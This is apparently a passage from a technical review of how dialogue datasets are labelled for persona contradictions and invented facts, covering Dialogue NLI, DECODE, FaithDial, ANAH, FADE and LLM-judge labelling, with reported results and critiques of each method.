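Persona-Chat contains conversations in which people stay in character, but it has no labels for lines that break character. Welleck and colleagues added these labels in Dialogue NLI. They asked workers to reduce each of its 10,832 persona sentences to a triple of a subject, a relation from a fixed list, and an object.

For example, "I have a pet dog" becomes the triple (i, have_pet, dog). A program then searches the lines of every speaker who had that sentence in their persona. If a line contains the word "dog", such as "No, but my dog sometimes does", the program gives it the same triple. Because the persona sentence and the line share a triple, the program labels them as entailment. To make a contradiction, it swaps the relation have_pet for not_have. It then pairs "I have a pet dog" with a line such as "I do not have a dog", whose triple is (i, not_have,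 dog).

The program swaps the object only where a second value would normally conflict with the first, as with a profession or a home town. It does not swap a dog for a cat, because many people have both. For numbers, it writes a new sentence with a different number. The last column of the table gives the share of test labels that people confirmed.

| Rule | Example pair | Label | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
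| Same triple | "it helps me focus for my chess tournaments" / "i like to play chess" | Entailment | 80% |
| Swap the relation | "i really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" / "i like to cook with food i grow in my garden" | Contradiction | 68% |
| Swap the object | "height is missing from my stature" / "i am 7 foot tall" | Contradiction | 67% |
| Change a number | "i have a brother and 3 sisters" / "i have a brother and four sisters" | Contradiction | 88% |
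| Pair independent relations | "my vehicle is older model car" / "i have pets" | Neutral | 65% |

Three annotators labelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, and Welleck and colleagues kept a pair if at least two agreed with the program's label. This left 12,376 pairs, so a quarter of the labels failed the check. One likely cause is that the program matched on single words. For example, a dog owner's complaint about a neighbour's dog would receive the triple for having a dog. The 310,110 training pairs were labelled with the same rules and probably have a similar share of bad labels. They were still much more useful for dialogue than existing data. A classifier trained on image captions got 46 per cent of the test pairs right, and the same classifier got 86 per cent right after training on Dialogue NLI.

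Welleck and colleagues used their best classifier to re-rank the replies of a dialogue model that chooses from a list of candidates. Each candidate gets a new score:

$$s_i' = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

Here *s_i* is the dialogue model's original score for candidate *i*, and *s*₁ and *s_k* are the scores of its first- and *k*-th-ranked candidates. The term *c_i* is the classifier's highest confidence that the candidate contradicts any persona sentence, or zero if it finds no contradiction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The experiment used λ = 1 and *k* = 10, so if the classifier is fully confident that the top-ranked reply contradicts the persona, that reply's score drops to that of the tenth. In one case the persona included "i love country music", but the model's first choice was "yes . i do not like country though." After re-ranking, a reply that began "i really like country"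 ranked higher.

In the main test, the model ranked 31 candidate replies at a time: the one a person had given, ten that agreed with it, ten that contradicted it and ten chosen at random. On the "haves" set, which covers things like pets and family, the share of top-ranked replies that were contradictions fell from 32.5 to 8.96 per cent. The starting figure is almost the same as the 32.3 per cent (ten in 31) that random choice would give. Yet 55.2 per cent of the model's top choices at the start agreed with the real reply, so it was good at finding the right subject but no better than chance at avoiding contradictions about it. Contradictions also fell from 17.6 to 4.1 per cent on a set about likes, and from 8.0 to 5.7 per cent on one about personal attributes.

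The labels for both the classifier and these tests came from the same triples, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be elsewhere. In live conversations, people judged 25 per cent of the original model's lines to be contradictions, compared with 16 per cent after re-ranking. These estimates are uncertain by 8 and 6 percentage points respectively, so the benefit is plausible but not firmly established.

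### Asking people to write contradictions

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, had people write contradictions for a dataset called DECODE. Workers read part of an existing conversation and added one or two lines, the last of which contradicted something said earlier. They also marked the earlier lines that it contradicted. The conversations came from four collections, including Wizard of Wikipedia and an extension of Persona-Chat.

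In one example, a speaker hopes the other will stay in touch with some old friends. When the other says that friends sometimes grow apart, the first speaker replies, "You should forget about them and go on with your life." No list of pets, jobs and hobbies would cover this contradiction, which is more like a sudden change of stance than a mistaken fact.

Each worker had to pass a short test and could write no more than 20 examples, which limited the influence of any one person's habits. The workers produced 17,713 contradicting dialogues. Three other people checked about 6,300 of them, and all three agreed on 4,121. None of the three saw a contradiction in 8 per cent of those they checked. Nie and colleagues used only the 4,121 verified dialogues for development and testing, and trained on the rest. They added an equal number of ordinary dialogues to each part.

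Nie and colleagues also collected a separate test set of 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the bot contradicting itself. In one, a bot says it is a stay-at-home mum, then says on its next turn that it has no children yet. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on different datasets and tested each version on these conversations. It got 84.69 per cent right after training on DECODE and 75.26 per cent after training on Dialogue NLI.

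Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of the examples. Dialogue NLI's examples come from rules applied to personal facts in one collection, whereas people wrote DECODE's contradictions about whatever came up in conversations from four collections. The form of the data probably matters too, because most of Dialogue NLI's examples pair a line of dialogue with a persona sentence, but a detector of self-contradiction has to compare two lines of dialogue. Size can't explain the difference, since DECODE has 27,184 training dialogues, less than a tenth of the number of pairs in Dialogue NLI. Human authorship alone isn't enough either, as the model scored only 70.52 per cent after training on ANLI, whose human-written examples come mostly from outside dialogue.

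Deliberately written contradictions have their own weakness as training data, which Nie and colleagues found when they tested two versions of the classifier. One compared the last line with each of the speaker's earlier lines separately. The other processed the whole conversation at once and did better on DECODE's own test, with 96.85 per cent correct against 93.19. But when the researchers deleted the lines that the ending contradicted, so that no contradiction remained, the whole-conversation version still flagged about two-thirds of the dialogues. It had apparently learned to recognise how people write an ending when they are trying to contradict something. It got only 70.03 per cent right on the chatbot conversations.

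Contradictions are also much rarer in ordinary use than in a balanced test. The full chatbot conversations contained 381 contradictions in 8,933 lines. The best classifier found 74 per cent of them, but only 24 per cent of the lines it flagged were contradictions. A developer who used it to clean training data would discard about three consistent lines for every contradiction removed.

Nie and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among 40 candidate replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Contradictions fell from 29.0 to 1.1 per cent when measured by the classifier, but only from 31.8 to 25.6 per cent when judged by humans. The classifier missed most of the remaining contradictions, so its score greatly overstated the improvement.

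### Personas from Reddit

Social media has far more conversation than crowdworkers can write. To make use of it, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering*, used Dialogue NLI's triples to fine-tune T5, a language model that converts one text into another. The model learned to read a line and write out its triple, or to indicate that the line contained no personal fact. They ran it on 5.6 billion Reddit comments, discarded badly formed or unlikely triples, and merged the rest into a profile for each speaker in a conversation. This produced 189 million conversations and 36 million personas.

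Because each persona came from the speaker's own replies, every persona in the data was relevant to some reply. A model trained on this data might learn to mention its persona at every opportunity. Hong and colleagues added unrelated facts from other speakers to each profile, so the model had to learn which facts were relevant. To avoid contradictions, they left out any fact of the same type as one already in the profile.

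In tests on Persona-Chat, training with personas raised the share of replies that expressed a persona fact from 11.6 to 42.7 per cent, but the share that contradicted the persona hardly changed, from 5.3 to 5.8 per cent. After further training on Persona-Chat, contradictions were 4.1 per cent for the model trained with personas and 5.0 per cent for the model trained without them. Nearly all of the benefit came from replies that had previously been neutral. Human raters scored persona consistency at 0.42 instead of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that scale gives a point for mentioning the persona and none for staying neutral, so it also rewards the shift away from neutral replies.

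A model that talks about its persona more often does not necessarily contradict it less. The extraction tool and the classifier that produced the automatic scores were also both trained on Dialogue NLI. An error in its labels could therefore affect both the training data and the scores, and nobody would notice it from the scores.

### Conversations written by models

Jandaghi and colleagues had a language model write both the personas and the conversations. Starting from Persona-Chat, the model generated new persona sentences, and an NLI classifier rejected any that contradicted the rest of a profile. The model then wrote several conversations for each pair of profiles. The same model, prompted as a critic, removed conversations that were toxic or conflicted with a persona, then selected the best of the rest as examples for the next round. The resulting dataset, Synthetic-Persona-Chat, has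 20,000 conversations.

Jandaghi and colleagues call a conversation *D* "faithful" if, for every persona sentence π,

$$P(\pi \mid D) \ge P(\pi)$$

A conversation has role consistency if reading it doesn't make any part of the persona less likely, so the surfer's invented cove would pass.

Over three rounds, the conversations became more convincing but not more consistent. When judges were asked which of two conversations was artificial, they picked the generated one 17.2 per cent of the time after the first round and 8.8 per cent after the third, with many ties. Over the same rounds, the share that human annotators found consistent with the personas fell from 78.5 to 76.6 per cent, so about a fifth of the conversations had a fault that the critic was meant to remove. Jandaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the model's ability limits the quality of the data, because the same model writes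 and judges the conversations.

In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent drift by planning the whole conversation in advance. They first tested whether consistent training data matters by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of about 10,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. On a ten-point scale, the models scored 6.70 for consistency after training on highly consistent conversations, 6.55 after a random sample and 5.33 after inconsistent ones. Removing inconsistent conversations therefore looks much more important than finding highly consistent ones.

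Chen and colleagues then defined nine user intents, such as solving a problem or seeking emotional support, each with a typical course for the conversation. A technical support conversation, for instance, moves from diagnosing a problem to improving the solution. For each scenario, the model Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct first wrote the full sequence of user questions, called the "skeleton". It then wrote all the answers in a single pass, so that early answers could allow for later questions. This produced about 15,000 conversations with 224,392 utterances.

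They report that training on this data improves consistency by 20 to 30 per cent, but the gain depends heavily on the comparison. The table gives the average consistency scores of three models after fine-tuning on different data.

| Model | Weakest rival dataset | Best rival dataset | ConsistentChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.09 | 7.10 | 7.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.48 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.50 | 6.34 | 6.65 |

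The improvement is 20 to 26 per cent over the weakest rival and 3 to 5 per cent over the best. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned for chat, scored 7.63 without any of this data, so a developer who starts from a finished chat model may gain nothing.

One of the two LLM judges that produced the scores also wrote the data, so it may favour its own style, although the other judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also preferred ConsistentChat for two of the three models. A bigger limitation is that the judges' instructions covered flow, coherence and staying on topic but did not mention contradictions. A royal chef who talked fluently about stew could still score well if he gave two different accounts of how he got the job.

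### Human or generated data?

Generating data takes far less human effort than collecting it. Persona-Chat needed people to write the personas, rewrite them and hold every conversation. By 2026, researchers could generate several times as much data for a single experiment. For *RePlay* (2026), which builds spoken characters that answer from a fixed list of lines, researchers used Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to create 100 characters with about 300 lines each, and they generated 52,768 training dialogues. *PersonaPlex* (2026), another speech system, used two open models to write its transcripts, starting with a setting such as a bank or restaurant and then adding a scenario. Personas take even less effort to produce. *PersonaArena* (2026) describes Persona Hub, a collection of one billion generated personas, and OpenCharacter, which uses them to train role-playing models. Researchers can also generate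 scenes from a particular character's life, as they did for Character-LLM.

A billion personas can cover far more occupations and interests than 1,155, but not necessarily the ways people talk. Jandaghi and colleagues trained a small model to pick the next line of a conversation. After training on generated conversations, it was right 68.8 per cent of the time on other generated conversations and 11.7 per cent of the time on human ones. The same type of model, trained on human conversations, was right 19.2 per cent of the time on human conversations. They take the high score as a sign that generated conversations are more coherent. It could equally mean that generated conversations are more predictable, which would prepare a model poorly for real users. They also say that their method can't produce realistic low-quality conversations, in which someone is interrupted or expresses themselves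 badly. *RePlay* addressed part of this problem by deliberately making a quarter of the visitors' lines vague, so that the model would learn to use the context or ask for clarification.

Conversations written by people and by models both contain errors, but people's errors are easier to find. Workers copied their personas, talked too much about themselves and sometimes wrote intended contradictions that nobody else saw as contradictory. Other people noticed these problems, so the researchers could change the instructions or discard the examples. A model that checks a conversation it wrote may miss its own mistakes. Using a different model as the checker should help, unless both learned from the same faulty labels.

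The results favour using generated or extracted conversations for volume and human-written ones for correction and testing. Hong and colleagues got their lowest contradiction rate by training on millions of Reddit conversations, then on the much smaller Persona-Chat. DECODE's few thousand verified contradictions are a better test of the contradiction detector than any number of pairs made by the same rules as its training data.

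## How are conversations labelled for invented facts, and does correcting them help?

Correcting invented facts in the training conversations helps a lot. In one experiment, workers rewrote the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. People judged 23.2 per cent of a model's replies to be fabricated after it was trained on the corrected version, compared with 55.8 per cent after the same model was trained on the original. Labelling is difficult because someone has to decide which claims need support, and the main schemes differ in how they treat speakers' statements about themselves. Language models now produce many of the labels. Their labels match people's on most examples, but their errors tend to be in the same direction.

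### Labels for a whole reply

Dziri and colleagues audited Wizard of Wikipedia and two similar collections, giving every reply one of five labels based on the BEGIN scheme.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Entailment | The passage supports everything in the reply |
| Hallucination | The passage does not support the reply, even if the reply is true |
| Partial hallucination | The passage supports only part of the reply |
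| Generic | The reply is too vague to convey any fact ("Sounds good") |
| Uncooperative | The passage supports the reply, but the reply misleads or ignores the other speaker |

They also labelled what the speaker was doing, using six categories from a linguistic system called Verbal Response Modes. Disclosure reveals opinions, feelings or experiences, and edification gives objective information. The other four are advisement, confirmation (agreeing, disagreeing or sharing an idea), question and acknowledgement. The wizard's love of surfing is a partial hallucination with disclosure, and the line about the cove and the Pacific is a hallucination that mixes disclosure with edification. The distinction matters for correction because an editor can use a passage about waves to fix a wrong ocean, but not to find out where the speaker surfs.

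To check whether annotators agree, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here *P̄* is how often pairs of annotators gave the same label, and *P̄ₑ* is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how common each label was. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two linguists in the audit reached 0.89 for the BEGIN labels and 0.78 for the speech acts on Wizard of Wikipedia.

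The BEGIN benchmark uses only three labels: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. In a pilot for *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) tried to separate unsupported additions, contradictions and off-topic remarks, but the boundaries were hard to define. They kept "generic" as a separate label because a reply that expresses uncertainty does less harm than a misleading one. Their annotators labelled 12,288 replies from four models, each trained on the three collections, and found about 70 per cent not attributable.

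### Which claims need checking?

BEGIN compares a reply with one passage. Google's LaMDA, a family of chat models with up to 137 billion parameters, had to talk about anything, so its developers needed a rule for when to look something up. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had workers go through the model's replies turn by turn and ask three questions:

1. Does the reply make a claim that might need an outside source?
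2. Is the claim about something other than the persona that the model has improvised?
3. Does it go beyond common knowledge?

If any answer was no, the worker left the reply unchanged. Otherwise, the worker searched for evidence, rewrote the reply to fit it, and cited any web page they used. "I baked three cakes last week" needed no source, but a birth date for Julius Caesar might. In one version of the task, a claim counted as common knowledge if three workers all knew it was true.

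LaMDA learned to imitate the workers from about 40,000 turns labelled in this way. It turned a draft reply into a search query, then used the draft and the search result to write either a corrected reply or another query. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft praised the way her work had changed and said she had inspired Miró, although he was active until the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. After two searches, LaMDA dropped the claim about Miró and mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. It also called her life "so inspiring", an opinion that the rules did not cover.

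Of the fine-tuned model's replies that made claims about the outside world, 73.2 per cent could be attributed to known sources, and 65 per cent carried a citation where one was required. People with the same search tools did much better.

Thoppilan and colleagues also had LaMDA play Mount Everest, setting the role with a single greeting. Workers judged 91 per cent of the fine-tuned model's replies consistent with the role, but about 30 per cent contained facts that they could not trace to a known source. Fine-tuning had raised consistency only slightly, from 85 per cent, but it raised the share of replies judged helpful, which had to be correct, from 18 to 65 per cent.

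Under LaMDA's rules, a worker would leave "I absolutely love to surf" unchanged and check the claim about the Pacific. FaithDial's workers corrected both. A developer who merged the two datasets would train a model on opposite labels for the same kind of sentence.

### Rewriting Wizard of Wikipedia

Dziri and colleagues built FaithDial by correcting existing conversations, which is faster than writing new ones. Correction also leaves two versions of many turns, one supported and one not, and a model can learn from the contrast. They chose Wizard of Wikipedia because most of its unsupported replies mix fact with invention, so workers could keep part of each reply. In CMU-DoG, 61.4 per cent of the replies had no support at all. Wizard of Wikipedia's passages are also short, at about 27 words.

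Workers labelled each of the wizard's replies with BEGIN and speech-act categories, then edited it based on those labels. If a reply was hallucinated, they replaced whatever the passage did not support with something it did. They had to paraphrase, and software checks stopped them from copying. If the passage did not answer the seeker's question, they made the wizard admit this and offer a related fact. They added content to generic replies and made uncooperative ones respond to the seeker. If an edit meant the seeker's next line no longer made sense, they changed that line too.

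To control quality, the researchers required applicants to pass a 20-question test and then a pilot round, during which they emailed applicants about their mistakes. During the main round, a linguistics student checked about ten tasks per worker every day and rejected poor work. Only ten workers made it through, and they earned about $17 to $18 an hour.

The finished dataset has 5,649 conversations and 50,761 utterances. The workers edited 84.7 per cent of the wizard's replies and 28.1 per cent of the seeker's.

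Because there is no obvious way to measure whether two people have made the same edit, Dziri and colleagues asked three new workers to redo 500 replies and compared the labels they assigned along the way. Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 for the BEGIN labels and 0.61 for the speech acts. The audit reports the same two figures for its own crowd workers on 500 replies, so this may be the same exercise. This agreement suggests that workers recognised faults consistently, but not that they repaired them equally well. Three more workers then judged the edited replies directly and found 94.4 per cent of them faithful, compared with 20.9 per cent in the original collection.

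The corrected wizard also talks differently. In the original, 98.9 per cent of the faithful replies did little more than state facts. In FaithDial, more than a third of the faithful replies also ask a follow-up question, and many acknowledge what the seeker has just said. The wizard also often admits to not knowing something. A linguist read 45 of the conversations and found that 48 per cent contained something the wizard could not answer from the passage. Half of the resulting admissions followed factual questions, 30 per cent followed personal ones, and 20 per cent followed requests for an opinion.

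### Training on the corrected conversations

To test the effect on a model, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on each version of the data. Three people judged each of 200 replies from every model. A critic, a classifier trained to spot unfaithful replies, also scored the models' output. The table shows the percentage of replies judged fabricated.

| Training data | Method | People | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
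| Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8 | 46.5 |
| Original | Control labels | 44.2 | 45.2 |
| Original | Loss truncation | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Corrected | Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.2 | 4.3 |
| Corrected | Control labels | 20.8 | 5.7 |
| Corrected | Loss truncation | 24.2 | 4.0 |
| Corrected | Contrastive loss | 19.9 | 1.4 |

The CTRL model from the audit uses control labels. Loss truncation skips training examples with an unusually high loss, on the theory that many of them are faulty. On the original data, both methods reduced fabrication by 11 to 13 points. Training on FaithDial instead, with no special method, reduced it by more than 32 points, even though FaithDial's training set is only about a third as large.

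Training on the corrected data also made ordinary T5's replies more cooperative and engaging. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters' average scores rose from 2.97 to 3.63 for cooperativeness and from 1.72 to 2.33 for how engaging the replies were. Control labels still lowered ratings, as they had in the audit, with cooperativeness at only 2.55.

The best variant added a contrastive loss called InfoNCE to the usual training:

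$$\mathcal{L}_{InfoNCE} = -\log \frac{\exp(c^\top x^+)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(c^\top x')}$$

Here *c* is the embedding of the conversation and passage, and *x*⁺ is the embedding of the faithful reply. The sum covers the faithful reply and up to eight unfaithful ones. Some of the unfaithful replies are original replies that workers had labelled as hallucinations. The others came from a model given a passage in which the researchers had swapped verbs or names. With eight unfaithful replies, the loss is log 9, or about 2.2, if all nine replies match the context equally well. It approaches zero as the faithful reply comes to match much better than the rest.

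Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrected data, this lowered fabrication from 23.2 to 19.9 per cent. Dziri and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but it amounts to about seven fewer fabricated replies in 200. Most of the overall reduction came from the rewritten conversations.

The change was also large for questions the passage could not answer. People judged 83.2 per cent of the best variant's responses to 200 such questions appropriate, compared with 33.3 per cent for a baseline trained on the original data. That baseline used loss truncation, so the two models differed in both data and training method. The data probably matters more here as well, since the corrected data has many examples in which the wizard admits ignorance and continues the conversation.

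Some of the benefit carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, a T5 model trained only on FaithDial fabricated in 41.0 per cent of its replies, compared with 71.4 per cent for one trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4 and 68.4 per cent. But raters found the FaithDial model less cooperative and less engaging on TopicalChat.

T5 is small and old by the standards of 2026, and these models were given the right passage. But Gekhman and colleagues later tested a larger model without giving it any passages, and also found that training on "I don't know" made the remaining answers more reliable.

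### A critic that learned the wrong lesson

Before the correction, the critic's fabrication rates were close to people's, at least for two of the three models. Afterwards, the critic flagged fabrication in 1 to 6 per cent of replies, while people found it in 20 to 24 per cent. It missed almost all of the fabrication by the best variant, flagging 1.4 per cent of replies compared with people's 19.9 per cent.

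A likely reason is the way Dziri and colleagues assembled the critic's training data. They used about 14,000 lines from the original wizards as examples of unfaithful replies, and about 20,000 lines, including all the newly edited replies, as examples of faithful ones. A critic could therefore do well by learning the writing style of FaithDial's ten workers. A model trained on those workers' replies also writes in that style, whether or not the passage supports what it writes. The researchers did not test this explanation, but Nie and colleagues' classifier had a similar weakness when it flagged contradictory-sounding endings after the contradiction was gone.

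A developer also can't fix the problem by adding a constant to the critic's score, because the critic's error isn't always in the same direction. When the FaithDial model talked about TopicalChat's subjects, the critic flagged too many of its replies, 59.3 per cent compared with the 41.0 per cent that people flagged.

### Contradiction labels do not find fabrications

Datasets of contradictions already existed when Dziri and colleagues began, and reusing them would have taken less work. They fine-tuned the same classifier on several datasets and tested each version on their own labels for faithful and unfaithful replies.

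| Training data | Correct on fabrication labels |
|---|---|
| Dialogue NLI | 30.9% |
| DECODE | 38.5% |
| MNLI (general sentence pairs) | 81.6% |
| FaithDial's own labels | 86.5% |

The detectors trained on dialogue contradictions did worse than random guessing, which would get about half of a two-way choice right. Part of the reason is that an invented detail can be neutral, like the hidden cove, which contradicts nothing. That can't be the whole reason, because a detector that never flagged anything should still get the faithful replies right.

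Another possible cause is shared wording. Dziri and colleagues found in the BEGIN study that automatic measures gave higher average scores to unsupported replies that copied phrases from the passage than to supported replies in new words. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the original wizards often copied long phrases, while the FaithDial workers were told to paraphrase. A detector that relies on shared wording would tend to misjudge both sets of replies.

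MNLI's high score shows that inference data in general can be useful. MNLI also contains contradictions, but its sentence pairs come from many kinds of written and spoken English, of which casual conversation is only one. We can safely conclude only that labels for dialogue contradictions can't replace labels for missing support, even though both come from comparing two pieces of text.

No detector did well on BEGIN's three labels. The best reached an F1 score of 46 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its findings that are right). The one trained on Dialogue NLI reached 26 to 27. However, the researchers had mapped the NLI label "neutral" to BEGIN's "generic", so even a perfect NLI classifier would have labelled both the hidden cove example and "Hello there!" as generic.

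### Labels for single sentences

Labelling each sentence of a reply shows a model which part was wrong, unlike a single label for the whole reply. *ANAH* (2024) describes a dataset of about 12,000 labelled sentences from 4,300 answers in English and Chinese. Each label includes the relevant piece of a reference document, a type (no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable or no fact) and, where needed, a correction. In an answer about the mathematician Omar Khayyam, one sentence names a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The reference document gives the title as "On the division of a quadrant of a circle", so the sentence is labelled "contradictory" and the correction replaces the title. The next sentence credits him with helping to develop the decimal system. The reference document does not mention this, so the sentence is labelled "unverifiable" and the correction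 deletes the claim.

Labelling one answer took a person about 20 minutes, so the researchers had GPT-4 label everything first and people check and refine its work. GPT-4 and the human annotators gave the same type to 86.97 per cent of sentences and agreed on 78.98 per cent of the corrections. This agreement could be somewhat inflated, because people may be inclined to keep a label they are shown. A smaller model, fine-tuned on the finished labels, reached 81.01 per cent accuracy, but only about 60 per cent without the reference documents. *ANAH-v2* (2024) later split the task into three steps because labelling in a single step had not been accurate enough. The annotator decides whether there is a fact to check, finds the evidence, and then chooses the type.

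The sentence labels also show that fabrications tend to occur together. In English answers, a sentence was fabricated 58.51 per cent of the time if an earlier one had been, and 14.61 per cent of the time otherwise. Most of this gap may exist because the answers came from two sources, one much worse than the other, and not because one fabrication leads to another. GPT-3.5, with a reference document, fabricated in about 9 per cent of its sentences, while an early version of InternLM-7B, without one, did so in about 57 per cent. *ANAH* gives a single pair of figures for each language, apparently for both sources together. In an even mixture of the two, even if earlier fabrications had no effect on later ones, the second sentence would be fabricated about 50 per cent of the time after a fabricated first sentence and 24 per cent of the time after a sound one.

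GPT-4's weakest label was "no fact", on which it matched people only 28.67 per cent of the time. This type made up about 2 per cent of ANAH's sentences, but it is far more common in conversation. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, built a dataset called DDFC to identify sentences that need no fact check. They split wizards' replies from FaithDial's source data into sentences, and workers answered up to three yes-or-no questions about each:

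1. Does it only agree, disagree or give feedback? If so, it needs no check.
2. Does it provide new information? If not, it is a suggestion or the like and needs no check.
3. Is everything in it based on the speaker's own opinions, experiences or feelings? If so, it needs no check. Otherwise it does.

All three workers agreed on 60 per cent of the sentences. The researchers discarded the 3 per cent on which all three differed, leaving 1,317. Only 39.9 per cent of these needed a fact check.

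A fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters classified 88.33 per cent of test sentences correctly, compared with 57.73 per cent for GPT-4 without fine-tuning. GPT-4 exempted nearly every sentence, and a rule that exempted all of them would have been just as accurate. More recent models may do better.

Kamei and colleagues want to remove such sentences before checking the rest, so that a chat model can be both factual and pleasant. Like LaMDA's rules, this exempts personal experience, which is risky. In one of their examples, workers exempted a person's anecdote about having low back pain and finding that a few weeks of rest usually help. A chat model that said the same thing would be giving medical reassurance based on an experience it had invented.

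### Errors made to order

When a program inserts the error, nobody has to label it by hand. Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) built a dataset this way, called FADE, in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*. They started with conversations about films, books, music and sport, in which each turn came with facts from a structured database. Where a reply correctly named Christopher Nolan, their program might substitute Steven Spielberg (similar but wrong), Joe Biden (a person, but from another field) or Warner Bros. (not a person).

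Workers also examined 800 replies from a fine-tuned GPT-2 to find out which errors real models make. Between 21 and 37 per cent of the replies contained a fabricated name or fact, depending on the method used to select words. Near misses like the Spielberg one were the most common errors and the hardest to detect. Detectors trained on FADE reached an F1 score of 75 for them, compared with 87 to 91 for the other types.

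On 500 examples that people had verified, the best FADE detector scored 94 and one trained on FaithDial scored 22. That comparison favours FADE, because 300 of the examples came from its own program. On FaithDial's labels, the best FADE detector scored 71, below the 82 from plain MNLI training. These results suggest that a detector trained on swapped names finds swapped names well but will miss much of what a chatty model makes up about itself, although Das and colleagues describe their models as generalising well.

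### Labels written by language models

By 2025, language models were doing the work that Google had given to people for LaMDA. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Claude models searched the web and labelled the people, places and other entities in long answers. A detector trained on these labels scored about the same whether Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 had labelled the test answers. This shows that the two related models agree, but they could both be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their check against human judgement was small.

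Even people find it difficult to mark the exact words that are wrong. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports that annotators of an earlier dataset, RAGTruth, were consistent on 91.8 per cent of whole responses but only 78.8 per cent of marked passages. The same paper used GPT-4o to mark the words and found it reliable, but three people checked only 100 samples. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated automatic labels 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped them, so their ratings were not fully independent of the technology they were rating.

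Researchers still have people label test data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) collected up to six human labels per sample and counted an answer as unfaithful if any sentence in it was. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) edited errors into answers and dialogue summaries, then had people confirm them. Agreement between the annotators, measured by a statistic related to Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.83 in English to 0.74 in Hindi.

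Human labels contain errors too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compared labels from a GPT model and a Gemini model with the existing human ones. In roughly 9 per cent of cases, the two models agreed with each other but not with the human label. Both models' accuracy rose after people reviewed the disputed cases. Reviewers sided with the GPT model much less often when it alone disagreed with the human label, accepting its view in 8.33 per cent of such cases in one dataset and 30 per cent in another.

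A bigger problem than random error is that a model may be answering the wrong question. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define two labels for an answer *a*, given a short reference answer *R*:

$$y_{faith} = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\exists c : R \not\models c\bigr]$$

$$y_{fact} = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\exists c : R \models \neg c \;\lor\; (\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\,\text{true}(c))\bigr]$$

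Here *c* is any claim in the answer, and 1 means "hallucinated". The faithfulness label is 1 if the answer makes a claim that the reference doesn't support. The factuality label is 1 only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. Suppose the question is about Australia's capital and the reference is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra, where parliament moved from Melbourne in 1927" is correct, but its faithfulness label is 1 because the reference doesn't mention the move.

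Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers for factual correctness and a second person label 300 of them. The two agreed strongly, with a kappa of 0.81. Agreement between the human labels and those from seven LLM judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, was substantially lower overall. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge whether an answer was factually correct, rather than whether the reference supported it, improved agreement with people and made false alarms a smaller share of the errors. More capable judges were not necessarily less biased toward false alarms. A chat model trained on labels with this bias would learn to leave out true details.

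A very accurate judge can still be biased in a way that matters for training. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with people on 95.3 per cent of 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It accepted only 0.46 per cent of the answers that people had marked incorrect, but rejected 8.5 per cent of those they had marked correct. The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incompletely phrased, so training on such labels could penalise a model for being cautious.

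## How is consistency measured?

Researchers now usually measure consistency by having an LLM judge compare each reply with a reference, such as the persona or the model's earlier replies, and counting how often the two are consistent. The choice of reference strongly affects the result. In one study, chat models rarely contradicted their own earlier replies but often contradicted their persona. Opinions need separate tests, because a model can support euthanasia in one conversation and oppose it in the next without contradicting itself within either.

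### Three scores for the same conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues score a conversation in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. All three use the judge's verdict *J*, which is 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. Let *P* be the persona and *r*₁ to *r*_T the model's replies. "Prompt-to-line" consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona:

$$C_{persona} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

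The judge sees each reply on its own, without the rest of the conversation.

"Line-to-line" consistency leaves the persona out and compares each reply with all the earlier ones:

$$C_{replies} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because the formula takes the minimum, a reply scores 0 if it conflicts with any earlier reply. To save computing time, the judge reads the whole conversation so far and lists the lines that conflict with the new reply, instead of checking every pair.

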